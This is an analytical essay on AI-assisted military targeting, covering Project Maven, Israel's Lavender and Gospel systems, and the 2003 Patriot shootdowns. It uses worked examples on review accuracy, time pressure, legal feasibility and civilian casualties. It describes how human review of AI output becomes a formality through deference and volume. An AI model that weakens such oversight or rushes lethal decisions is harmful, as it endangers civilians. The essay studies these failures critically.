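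The premise about accuracy therefore holds for some tasks in some places. A member of the Maven team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but the figures for tanks show that it can be. Kraus recounts that the American special operators who first received the software in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. That was reasonable, because more than half of its detections were wrong. With a contractor's help, they later found that the models could sometimes spot people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. By then, refusing even to look at the software's output would have been harder to defend. Calibrated reliance requires a force to revisit such decisions as the evidence changes.

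### What a human review adds

Defenders of these systems usually answer doubts about accuracy by saying that a person checks the output. CSIS argues that because people validate the labels, Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That depends on how well the reviewers tell correct labels from false ones.

Suppose a system searches 1,000 objects, of which 20 are rocket launchers. It finds 90 per cent of the launchers, which is 18, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980 objects, which is 49. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27 per cent, are correct. Two reviewers then check the flags. Each accepts 95 per cent of the correct flags, but the careful reviewer rejects 80 per cent of the false ones, while the reviewer who defers to the software rejects only 30 per cent.

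| Stage | Real launchers kept | Other objects kept | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's flags, no review | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| After the deferential reviewer | 17.1 | 34.3 | 33% |
| After the careful reviewer | 17.1 | 9.8 | 64% |

(The figures are invented, and the decimals are averages over many such searches.)

The system is very useful here, despite its many false flags. If the staff had time to examine only 67 objects and chose them at random, they would expect to find one or two launchers. The careful reviewer, who examines the system's 67 flags instead, finds 17. But the deferential reviewer also leaves about 34 objects on the list that are not launchers.

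The effect of a check can be calculated using odds. Before the search, the odds that an object is a launcher are 20 to 980. The system flags 90% of launchers and 5% of other objects, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90/5, or 18, giving 18 to 49. A reviewer's approval multiplies the odds again, by the share of real launchers he keeps divided by the share of false flags he keeps. This is 95/20, or 4.75, for the careful reviewer and 95/70, or about 1.4, for the deferential one. An officer who approves everything leaves the odds unchanged.

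Even 64 per cent is a poor basis for a strike, since more than a third of the approved objects are not launchers. If a second reviewer were as careful as the first and the two made their mistakes independently, the share of launchers would rise to about 89 per cent, but it would stay at 64 per cent if the second reviewer just trusted the first.

Independence in this sense depends more on evidence and reasoning than on job titles. Suppose the system mistakes fuel lorries for launchers because they have the same outline from above. An officer who looks at the same overhead photograph, already labelled "launcher", will probably make the same mistake, even if he belongs to a different unit. He would have a real chance of seeing the difference if he had a drone image from the side, or if he judged the photograph before seeing the label and was better than the software at recognising lorries.

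A review therefore adds value only to the extent that it is independent of the system, because a reviewer who repeats the system's mistakes can't remove them. The reviewer must also be able to tell correct flags from false ones. An officer who tossed a coin over each flag would be independent, but would discard half of the launchers without raising the share of correct targets. The experiments on automation bias suggest that real reviewers will defer to the system somewhat, and a heavy workload may make them defer more. A force can test whether its own reviewers reject closer to 80 per cent or 30 per cent of false flags by planting some among the real ones and counting how many they reject.

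CSIS's most striking evidence for Maven comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. This is good evidence of efficiency, but CSIS gives no figures for mistaken targets, so it doesn't establish when it is reasonable to rely on Maven's output. The work eliminated surely included copying data between systems, but it may also have included independent checking, which a force would need to preserve deliberately.

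### Tools that look for reasons not to strike

The argument for a duty to use software is strongest when staff use it to search for civilians or for errors in a target they have already chosen. If such a tool can only remove targets or delay strikes, its false alarms waste time and sometimes cause commanders to miss a military opportunity, but they do not add a civilian object to the target list. The tool may be worth consulting even if most of its warnings are wrong, provided that someone can check them quickly.

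Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, makes a similar case about the American missile strike on a school in Minab in February 2026. Computer vision can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and detect changes that people overlook, but reviewers normally request a comparison only if they have noticed an anomaly. Military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone had requested one at Minab. A force that runs this software only when a person is already suspicious loses much of the software's value.

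One of Maven's developers made a similar claim about the Kabul drone strike of August 2021. According to Kraus, the developer wrote that the ten victims would still be alive if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Faster detection might have revealed children near the car, but the crew's main error was to read ordinary behaviour as preparation for a bombing, and software that put a box around each person would not have corrected that.

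Such checks can also do harm if a commander takes "no civilians detected" as proof that a building is empty when the camera cannot see through its roof.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

More accurate targeting can still kill more civilians if a force uses it to strike more often. In a hypothetical case, a force that carries out 100 strikes with a 10 per cent error rate hits the wrong target 10 times. If software cuts the error rate to 5 per cent but the force carries out 300 strikes, it hits the wrong target 15 times. The law applies to each attack separately, so the higher total would not by itself make any strike unlawful, but it would refute the claim that the software had saved lives.

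Shabibi's investigation, which The Intercept published with the monitoring group Airwars on 18 November 2026, looks for the effect of early Maven on civilian harm. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. According to Airwars' version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven reached Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after, and Bot Mutiny gives the counts:

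| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum civilian death toll rose from 0.39 to 0.52 per strike. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes and about 19 to the higher toll per strike. The share of harmful strikes also rose, from about 9 of 64 to at least 31 of 153, but a difference of that size would often arise by chance.

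The comparison cannot show that Maven caused the increase, because too much else changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. This removed the Obama administration's "near certainty" requirement there. The Trump administration also allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

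The timing could partly separate the two explanations. The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes months under both the old and new rules. If strikes and deaths had already risen sharply between March and December 2017, the rules would be the better explanation. If they rose only in 2018, Maven would become a more likely cause, although the operators had at first disconnected it. The two-year totals combine these periods, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is better.

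Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and his main conclusion is only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this, but they could easily have hidden a modest benefit. If looser rules had raised deaths per strike by half while Maven cut them by a tenth, the totals would look much the same. The study is a good reason to reject confident claims that early Maven protected civilians, but it is only weak evidence that Maven endangered them.

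The counts depend on local reports, which Airwars grades by reliability. Its separate tally, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths over the whole campaign since 2007, counting only reports that it graded as fair or that US forces confirmed. The minimums for Shabibi's four years add up to 104, more than the lower end of that estimate, so he probably used a broader or updated set of reports. The US military has acknowledged only five civilian deaths, too few to support any comparison. Its figures can also change. AFRICOM, the command responsible for Somalia, raised the toll of a strike on 1 April 2018 from two civilians to three in its *U.S. Africa Command Quarterly Civilian Harm Assessment Report* after outside groups supplied new information.

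The investigation includes no response from the Pentagon. A spokesperson for Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted reply contains no figures on errors or casualties.

Much of the uncertainty exists because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. It can evidently establish this in individual cases. When Airwars and The Independent asked about a strike on 2 February 2024, a military spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". If researchers had the same information for every strike in Somalia, they could compare strikes that used Maven with others carried out under the same rules in the same months.

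## Time pressure from the enemy and time pressure from the system

A careful reviewer can reject most of a system's false flags only if he has time to examine them. He may run short because the enemy is about to fire, because a superior has ordered a fast campaign, or because the software produces targets faster than anyone can check them. His screen may show the same 20-second countdown in all three cases, but ignoring it could get people killed if the enemy is about to fire and might do no harm in the other two.

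### Three sources of haste

The intended victims of an incoming missile have a fixed amount of time to respond. A crew targeting a truck carrying shells has a less strict deadline, but may lose sight of the truck if it waits. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls this kind of time shortage inherent. Its main example is nuclear early warning, where less than 30 minutes typically pass between launch and impact.

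A commander can also set the deadline. If he orders 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours of a war, staff have to approve a strike on a warehouse by a certain hour, even though the warehouse would still be there the next day.

Software can create time pressure even when nobody sets a deadline. When a model nominates targets faster than staff can check them, a queue forms and people hurry to shorten it. Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports in which anonymous Israeli sources described going from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and one compared the work to a factory. They call this shortage of time "induced" and blame it more on superiors who expected staff to keep pace with the machine than on the machine itself.

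System-imposed time pressure comes from the rate of machine output or a chosen operational tempo, not from the enemy or the target. A force can relieve it by changing the plan, adding reviewers, or raising the score required for the model to nominate a target. Faster software may help against an incoming missile, but if it only speeds up nomination, it lengthens the queue of targets awaiting review.

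Real operations mix time pressure from the enemy with time pressure from the system. Planners may want a fast opening because the enemy will scatter its launchers after the first bombs fall. An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical enemy commander who is about to leave a compound for an unknown destination. Striking him would be lawful, but it would almost certainly wreck secret ceasefire talks. His departure sets a real deadline, and whoever decides still has to weigh the talks against the chance of never finding him again.

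A useful test is what the force would lose if the officer took another hour. For the warehouse, that would usually be only a slot in the schedule.

### How volume alone creates urgency

Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to figures from Katrina Manson reported by GZERO Media. Ten review teams working round the clock would have a combined 14,400 minutes a day (10 × 24 × 60), which allows 14.4 minutes per target at the lower rate and 2.9 minutes at the higher one. If meals, briefings and handovers took up a quarter of that time, the figures would fall to 10.8 and 2.2 minutes. To keep 14.4 minutes per target at 5,000 a day, the force would need 50 teams on duty at all times.

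Manson's figures are processing rates, not strike rates. In an interview (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*), she put the number of targets struck in the war with Iran at about 12,000 by early April 2026, or roughly 300 a day since the end of February. Staff may discard most of what the system processes, and people may never review some of it. The calculation shows how quickly review time shrinks as volume grows, but not how long anyone spent on a target.

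The same caution applies to the War on the Rocks article's figure of about 86 seconds per decision for a force that carries out 1,000 strikes in 24 hours. The figure holds only if the force makes one decision at a time. Ten people deciding in parallel would each have ten times as long, and staff may have vetted many of the targets before the war began.

Volume creates urgency because unfinished work accumulates. If a proper check takes ten minutes, ten teams can complete 1,440 a day. They can check 1,000 targets a day with time to spare, but at 5,000 a day they end the first day with 3,560 unchecked, about two and a half days' work, and the backlog grows by the same amount every day. The evidence for a target at the back of the queue gets older while it waits, so the warehouse now seems urgent although nothing about it has changed.

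The queue also makes each careful check seem harder to justify. At 2.9 minutes per target, an officer who spends 20 extra minutes getting a newer photograph of the warehouse could have reviewed about seven other targets in that time. One of those might be a launcher that will fire tonight. The officer can see the queue growing, but only the new photograph would show him the twelve people in the furniture workshop.

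Amoroso and colleagues add two psychological reasons for going along with the list. One is the tendency, described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, to treat the information in view as all the information there is. The nominated targets are on the screen, but the officer must search for reasons against them. The other is the fear of blame. An officer who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong will answer for it personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. These explanations are plausible, but they come from general psychology, not from measurements of targeting staff. The aircraft experiments don't settle the matter either, because they could not isolate the effect of a deadline.

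### What is feasible under a deadline the force set itself

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify a target only as far as is "feasible", a word the Protocol does not define. The United Kingdom declared when it ratified the Protocol in 1998 that feasible means "practicable or practically possible", taking into account "all circumstances ruling at the time", including humanitarian and military considerations. A 1980 treaty protocol on incendiary weapons has almost the same definition.

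"Practically possible" excludes precautions that exist only in theory. A commander does not have to send a drone that is already over another town. The words "ruling at the time" exclude hindsight, so an assessor considers the weather, the danger to the crew, the available equipment and the time as they were when the commander decided. But the definition does not settle whether a circumstance still counts if the force itself created it. Suppose a campaign plan requires the warehouse strike by 2 a.m. A drone could easily photograph the building, but not until dawn, so the commander cannot check it before the deadline.

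There is a good case for taking the deadline into account. Military considerations are part of the definition, and speed is often one of them. A rapid opening that destroys air defences before the enemy can move them may save aircrews and perhaps shorten the war. Strikes also depend on one another, because tanker aircraft, escorts and gaps in enemy radar coverage may be available for only an hour. A court that ruled the 2 a.m. deadline unnecessary would be second-guessing the whole operation. Regardless of who wrote the plan, the officer on duty did not have the dawn photograph.

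The opposing argument is that the definition also includes humanitarian considerations, so a planner must take into account the loss of any check that protects civilians when choosing to move faster. Article 57 also binds those who plan an attack. The officer at 2 a.m. may have been unable to get a dawn photograph, but the planner could have ordered one a week earlier. A force that chooses when its campaign begins also decides how long its staff have to verify the targets beforehand.

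Feasibility also limits how much effort the law requires, but it does not make a doubtful target lawful. If an officer has time only to glance at an old photograph, and still has real doubt about whether a building is a school, the presumption of civilian use still applies. The officer can leave the target off that night's list.

The best way to reconcile these arguments is to judge the deadline target by target. A deadline that the force chose should excuse a thin check only if a fuller one would have defeated the deadline's purpose. Hitting a mobile launcher at 2 a.m. may depend on surprise, but hitting a warehouse usually doesn't. Even a warehouse can't always wait, because the enemy might hand out the shells inside as soon as the war starts. But someone must have a reason for the hurry that applies to that particular building, beyond the fact that the plan set the strike for 2 a.m.

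Amoroso and colleagues go further, arguing that the practice reported in Gaza, including checks of about 20 seconds, breached the duty to take precautions. Their chapter does not discuss what "feasible" permits, so the argument holds only if officers could have taken longer without losing anything of comparable military value. That is probably true of many targets in a long campaign, but an assessor would have to establish this from the facts of each strike.

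### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and a symbol on the screen showed one coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide. They sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply, and fired in self-defence.

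The emergency existed only because the computer had misclassified a Tornado aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. If the missile had been real, nobody could have extended that deadline. The board found that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have helped by producing new evidence, even if the crew had done nothing in the meantime.

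Several earlier decisions made a delay unlikely. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training this crew had completed focused on generic threats rather than on the specific threats from Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

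The automatic reply system also failed in both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display. All the coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The board concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and listed those rules among the accident's contributing factors.

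It is less certain whether the battery was in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, blames the Army's reliance on that mode for both of Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in the war. However, his paper, *Patriot Wars*, does not state which mode this battery was in. The British summary describes the crew as launching the missile. It also calls the battery's operation "autonomous", but the word there refers to operating without its own links to headquarters, not to automatic firing.

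The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Two mistaken shootdowns are a tiny error rate across 41,000 sorties, but they made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls that rate unacceptable. As with the depots, a system that rarely errs can still be wrong in a large share of its alarms when real threats are rare, and a crew trained to respond to every alarm within a minute had little chance to notice the errors.

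Hawley's 2007 report also quotes the Army's own inquiry, which criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley traces the operators' errors to choices that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier.

After the loss of the Tornado, Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars*, the Army first tried to fix the problem by putting launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. This pause worked as designed until electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries below him were in automatic mode, so his order was in effect a command to fire. The first available launcher fired, and the missile hit an American F/A-18.

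The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot batteries did not fire again in that war. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask permission, and that the coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more of them.

### Does AI free time for judgement?

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before such software, staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. CSIS also quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Good judgement does not require staff to keep doing that kind of work.

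Whether judgement benefits depends on how the force uses the time that software saves. Suppose each target once took 100 minutes of staff time, 97 for gathering data and 3 for analysis, and software cuts the gathering to 7 minutes. The force could spend the 90 minutes saved on analysis, examining each target for 93 minutes, or it could keep analysis at 3 minutes and handle ten times as many targets.

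The gains that Maven's supporters cite suggest that much of the time saved went into processing more targets. CSIS, drawing on Manson's book, reports a tenfold increase in targeting speed from computer vision and a further fivefold increase from language models. If those figures measured staff time per target, the 100 minutes would fall to 10 and then to 2, less than the 3 minutes that staff once spent on analysis alone. But they may instead measure something like the time between detecting a target and striking it, which can fall sharply without anyone thinking faster because data no longer have to wait for someone to copy them. Cukor's percentages may also be rough impressions. Even so, nobody can cite a fiftyfold gain in speed as evidence of more careful judgement without showing how staff used the time saved.

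Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has said that AI shortened some processes from days and hours to as little as seconds. Collecting coordinates faster is welcome, but it would be worrying if the time saved came from comparing a report with a second source. Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 suggests that Maven did more than remove clerical work. Of the six points in the decision cycle she studied where people had been involved, computers were replacing them at three and leaving them only a supervisory role at another, although a commander still made the final decision to strike.

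Amoroso and colleagues also doubt that AI will give leaders more time in nuclear early warning. Suppose that AI detects a launch two minutes sooner, but confirming the detection takes three minutes longer than it would with existing sensors. The president or prime minister then has one minute less to decide. Even a system that is accurate on average needs confirmation, because a single false alarm could start a nuclear war. Their argument shows only that a net saving isn't guaranteed. Officers have to confirm warnings from older sensors too, so only the additional checking offsets the time AI saves, and a quick look at an independent radar might take less time than the software saves.

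The War on the Rocks article acknowledges the same problem in targeting and proposes a second AI system that would challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds while the officer considered it. This could save him the work of searching for contrary evidence. It would add little if both systems relied on the same outdated photograph, and he would still need time to read the objections. At 2.9 minutes per target, an officer who receives three objections to every nomination may start dismissing them as quickly as he approves targets.

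Manson told Hendrix that judging whether staff vet targets adequately would require the military to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources support each target. These records would help, but they are easy to misread. An officer may leave a file open without reading it, and the sources may not be independent. A better test would be to plant false targets before and after the software is introduced and compare the share that staff catch. If AI frees time for judgement, that share should rise, or at least stay the same for subtler errors. If staff process five times as many targets and catch a smaller share, the time saved has not gone into judgement.

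### Minimum delays, scaled review and caps

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval might not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). One response is to require a minimum time before approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack.

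The number comes mainly from research on drivers who take back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, they cannot form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. The proposal excludes defences against munitions already in flight, such as systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a tank. Commanders could waive the delay for operational reasons, and could lengthen it where many civilians live nearby or the target is ambiguous.

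A driver looking up at a road can see most of the relevant facts, but an officer looking at "ammunition store, 0.91" cannot. After five seconds he will have understood the label without learning whether it is true. The evidence for keeping the delay short is also poorly suited to targeting. It comes from research in which soldiers identified others less well when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. This finding supports keeping maps current, but it doesn't support limiting how long an officer thinks about a warehouse.

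The proposal also uses the Tornado as an example, and puts the Patriot operator's time between detection and impact at less than ten seconds. The British inquiry's figure of about one minute is more reliable, because the board had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder. That figure also weakens the case for a five-second minimum, since the crew had about twelve times that long and still fired. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that five seconds might not have prevented the accident.

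The minimum would do even less to limit the number of targets approved. The table shows the most targets that ten teams working without a break could approve in a day if each check took a given time.

| Time per target | Most approvals in a day by ten teams |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 172,800 |
| 20 seconds | 43,200 |
| 2.9 minutes | About 5,000 |
| 14.4 minutes | 1,000 |

A force could comply with the five-second rule while approving far more targets than Maven processes. The 20-second checks reported in Gaza would also comply. The rule would still have some value, because it would prevent instant approval and automatic attacks on people. But by default it applies to decisions that are not time-critical, for which an officer could take much longer than five seconds.

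Giving riskier targets more review time makes better use of scarce staff. Amoroso and colleagues recommend designing systems to slow down the highest-stakes decisions. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 daily targets are close to homes or rest on old evidence. If the ten teams spend 15 minutes on each of these, they use 7,500 of their 14,400 minutes and have about 1.5 minutes for each of the other 4,500. The risky targets get about five times as much time as they would under an equal split, and the rest get about half as much.

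It is hard to decide which targets are risky before anyone has examined them. If a database lists a school as a barracks and shows no civilians nearby, the software will send it for the quick check. Sorting should therefore depend on facts that hold even if the label is wrong, such as the age of the newest photograph, the number of independent sources and whether the target can move. Reviewers could also give a random sample of the supposedly safe targets the full 15 minutes. Many mistakes in that sample would show that the sorting had failed.

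A cap on targets per reviewer directly limits volume. As a civilian precedent, US federal rules limit a laboratory technician who screens cervical smears to 100 slides in 24 hours, because a tired or hurried person misses the rare abnormal one. If reviewing a target takes 15 minutes and a team can concentrate for six hours of an eight-hour shift, the cap would be 24 targets per shift. With ten teams on duty at all times, there would be 30 team shifts a day and at most 720 approvals. A commander who wanted 5,000 targets a day would need about 208 team shifts or have to accept fewer targets.

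That choice is the main advantage of a cap, because it puts the burden of a faster tempo on the person who orders it instead of the officer at the screen. But a cap has drawbacks. A team might reach its limit just as enemy launchers appear, so the rule would need an exception for immediate threats, and commanders could stretch the exception to cover ordinary targets. A cap also doesn't ensure that anyone uses the 15 minutes well. The rule would also have to make clear that targets left over at the end of a shift remain unapproved, since otherwise the cap would create a list of targets that nobody had checked.

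## Institutional policies that set the conditions of review

The rules a force sets before any officer opens a file include how many targets an officer may handle per shift, who may approve a strike, what someone has to check first, whether a lawyer sees the file, and whether superiors reward officers for producing many targets or for getting them right. If these rules are lax, an army can truthfully report that a person reviewed every target even though the reviewer was required to do almost nothing.

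One way to judge a rule is to ask whether following it could have saved the furniture workshop. A rule that an officer must approve every strike would not have saved it, because Ames did approve the strike. That rule only records who made the decision. A rule that an analyst outside the nominating team must confirm the building's present use from a source the software did not use might have saved it, because the analyst would have had to check the building and would have had a chance to stop the strike.

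A mistake can also go unnoticed when two people both follow their instructions. The Department of Defense's *Damage Estimate Methodology* notes that positive identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates collateral damage. This is a sensible division of labour, but it means that the analyst may carefully estimate the danger to the houses across the road without asking whether the "ammunition store" really is one. In that case, her signature on the file is not evidence that the target was correctly identified.

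### The American casualty threshold

The American casualty threshold was the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV. Adams (2017) defines it as the maximum number of possible civilian casualties a decision-maker has authority to accept in one strike. If the forecast exceeded that number, the request went up the chain of command, sometimes as far as the president.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily in 2021 that the idea grew out of a missed shot on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. An armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving a house in Kandahar. A military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards, and the Americans lost him. A few months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. With a limit of six and four people nearby,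 a commander could fire and the lawyers would have to let the strike go ahead. The limit was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration.

Geoffrey Corn, one of the law-of-war specialists who debated Dill, defends the thresholds on different grounds. In his view, they were meant to determine when a commander had to pass a decision to someone more senior, not how much civilian harm was lawful. Below the limit, he argues, the commander still had to weigh the harm against the military advantage. Corn's account and Gersten's are compatible, because a limit that requires a second opinion on strikes above it can also discourage commanders from seeking one on strikes below it.

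Dorsey argues that the limit becomes an anchor in planning strikes that fall below it, so officers start from the number of deaths the policy tolerates and give less thought to precautions that might have avoided them. Decisions on one strike also influence the planning of the next, so the tolerated number can gradually rise. This is plausible, but she does not measure the effect. It would help to know how often commanders rejected a strike as disproportionate when the forecast was under the limit. If they almost never did, they were treating the limit as permission to strike.

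A casualty threshold can encourage poor decisions without being criminal. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, argues that critics who call such a threshold a war crime overlook the state of mind that the International Criminal Court's statute requires.

The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it stopped using the values in 2018 because they were neither effective nor useful. Gersten's experience suggests one reason. When he needed permission for a strike that might kill 15 civilians, he would wake General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, and "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to use his own judgement. This makes the approval step look like a formality, but Gersten presumably called only about strikes he thought worth waking a general for, and nobody has published how many strikes officers dropped, or redesigned with a smaller bomb, to stay under the limit.

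Some advocates for civilians regretted the change. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch valued the threshold because it forced a conversation about casualties. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that lower limits meant less harm to civilians. However, a command that sets a low limit is probably cautious in other ways too. David Deptula, a retired general, objected that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

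Thresholds also depend on accurate estimates, because even the lowest threshold will not send a strike to a higher commander if the estimate misses the people inside. In March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers in West Mosul set off explosives in the building and killed more than 100 civilians. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter, said that his team had used old census figures for Iraq in 2003, and that the Pentagon had not compared its predictions with actual deaths in more than 20 years.

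### Lavender and Gospel

The fullest public evidence on how policy can make review less thorough comes from Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began on 7 October 2023. They said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Gospel, its counterpart for buildings, produces targets "almost automatically", according to an earlier +972 report summarised by The Conversation.

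The army changed its targeting policy before it came to rely on software. In earlier wars, according to the officers, it targeted only senior militants for bombing in their homes, and staff spent a long time establishing each one's identity and rank. After 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, which meant tens of thousands of people whom its analysts had not been tracking. Only an automated system could produce a list of that size quickly.

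About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the lists. The officers said nobody had to examine the underlying intelligence on junior militants. An officer identified as B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man, because the militant groups have no women in their ranks.

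Checking that the speaker was male could catch a mistake only when the speaker was female. According to B., the most common error arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, all of whom would pass the check. The 20-second review time was therefore less of a problem than the instruction to check only the speaker's sex. Five minutes of listening under the same instruction would only have confirmed more reliably that the speaker was male.

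Lack of time does not fully explain the short check. B. said he did dozens of these checks a day. Sixty checks of 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so even with other duties he could probably have spent longer on some of them. Another officer said the reasoning behind the policy was that a junior militant did not justify the manpower and the army would accept the errors.

B.'s better argument for the machine was that, after the attacks of 7 October, he trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Anger may well have made some reviewers worse than the software. That would be a reason to choose calmer reviewers or require written evidence, but checking the target's sex does not protect anyone from an angry officer or a mistaken machine.

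The accepted error rate of 10 per cent may understate how often Lavender was wrong. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak, so at that rate about 3,700 of them would have been marked by mistake. But the sample tested the system at one setting, and B. said that on days without enough targets the army lowered the score needed for an attack. The people added were those the system was least sure about, so more than 10 per cent of them were probably mistakes. Another source said that the training data included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. If the checkers used the same loose definition, some of the 90 per cent they counted as correct were also wrong. A post by the Lieber Institute makes the related point that overly broad categories lead to systematically flawed results.

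### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of the officers' claims. The table shows those claims beside the IDF's reply to the Guardian.

| Question | +972 Magazine's sources | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A system that rates people and marks suspected militants for attack | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of confirmed operatives |
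| What did analysts have to check? | For junior militants, that the target was male | Independently, that each target met the legal definition |
| How did the army decide on civilian deaths? | A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 for each junior militant | An individual assessment of harm and advantage for each target |

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF's reply mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both could be accurate if some units ignored the directives.

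A larger New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), supports that possibility. It draws on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At least eight officers said that the amount of verification varied between units. Some units confirmed that a man was a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In others, according to three officers, an entry in Lavender was enough. The military replied that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. That safeguard would work only if the superior could see which checks the analyst had skipped.

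Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) identifies the most important fact, which is whether analysts vetted a target a second time before it went to the team planning the strike. With enough analysts to investigate each name, Lavender could have been a useful search tool. The directives seem to require this second vetting, but if the three officers are right, it was optional in practice, at least in some units.

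The IDF's denial that it uses any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In a 2023 lecture obtained by +972, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants and ranked the results. He was talking about its use in 2021, so the army may since have changed the tool or its purpose. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the IDF had earlier acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

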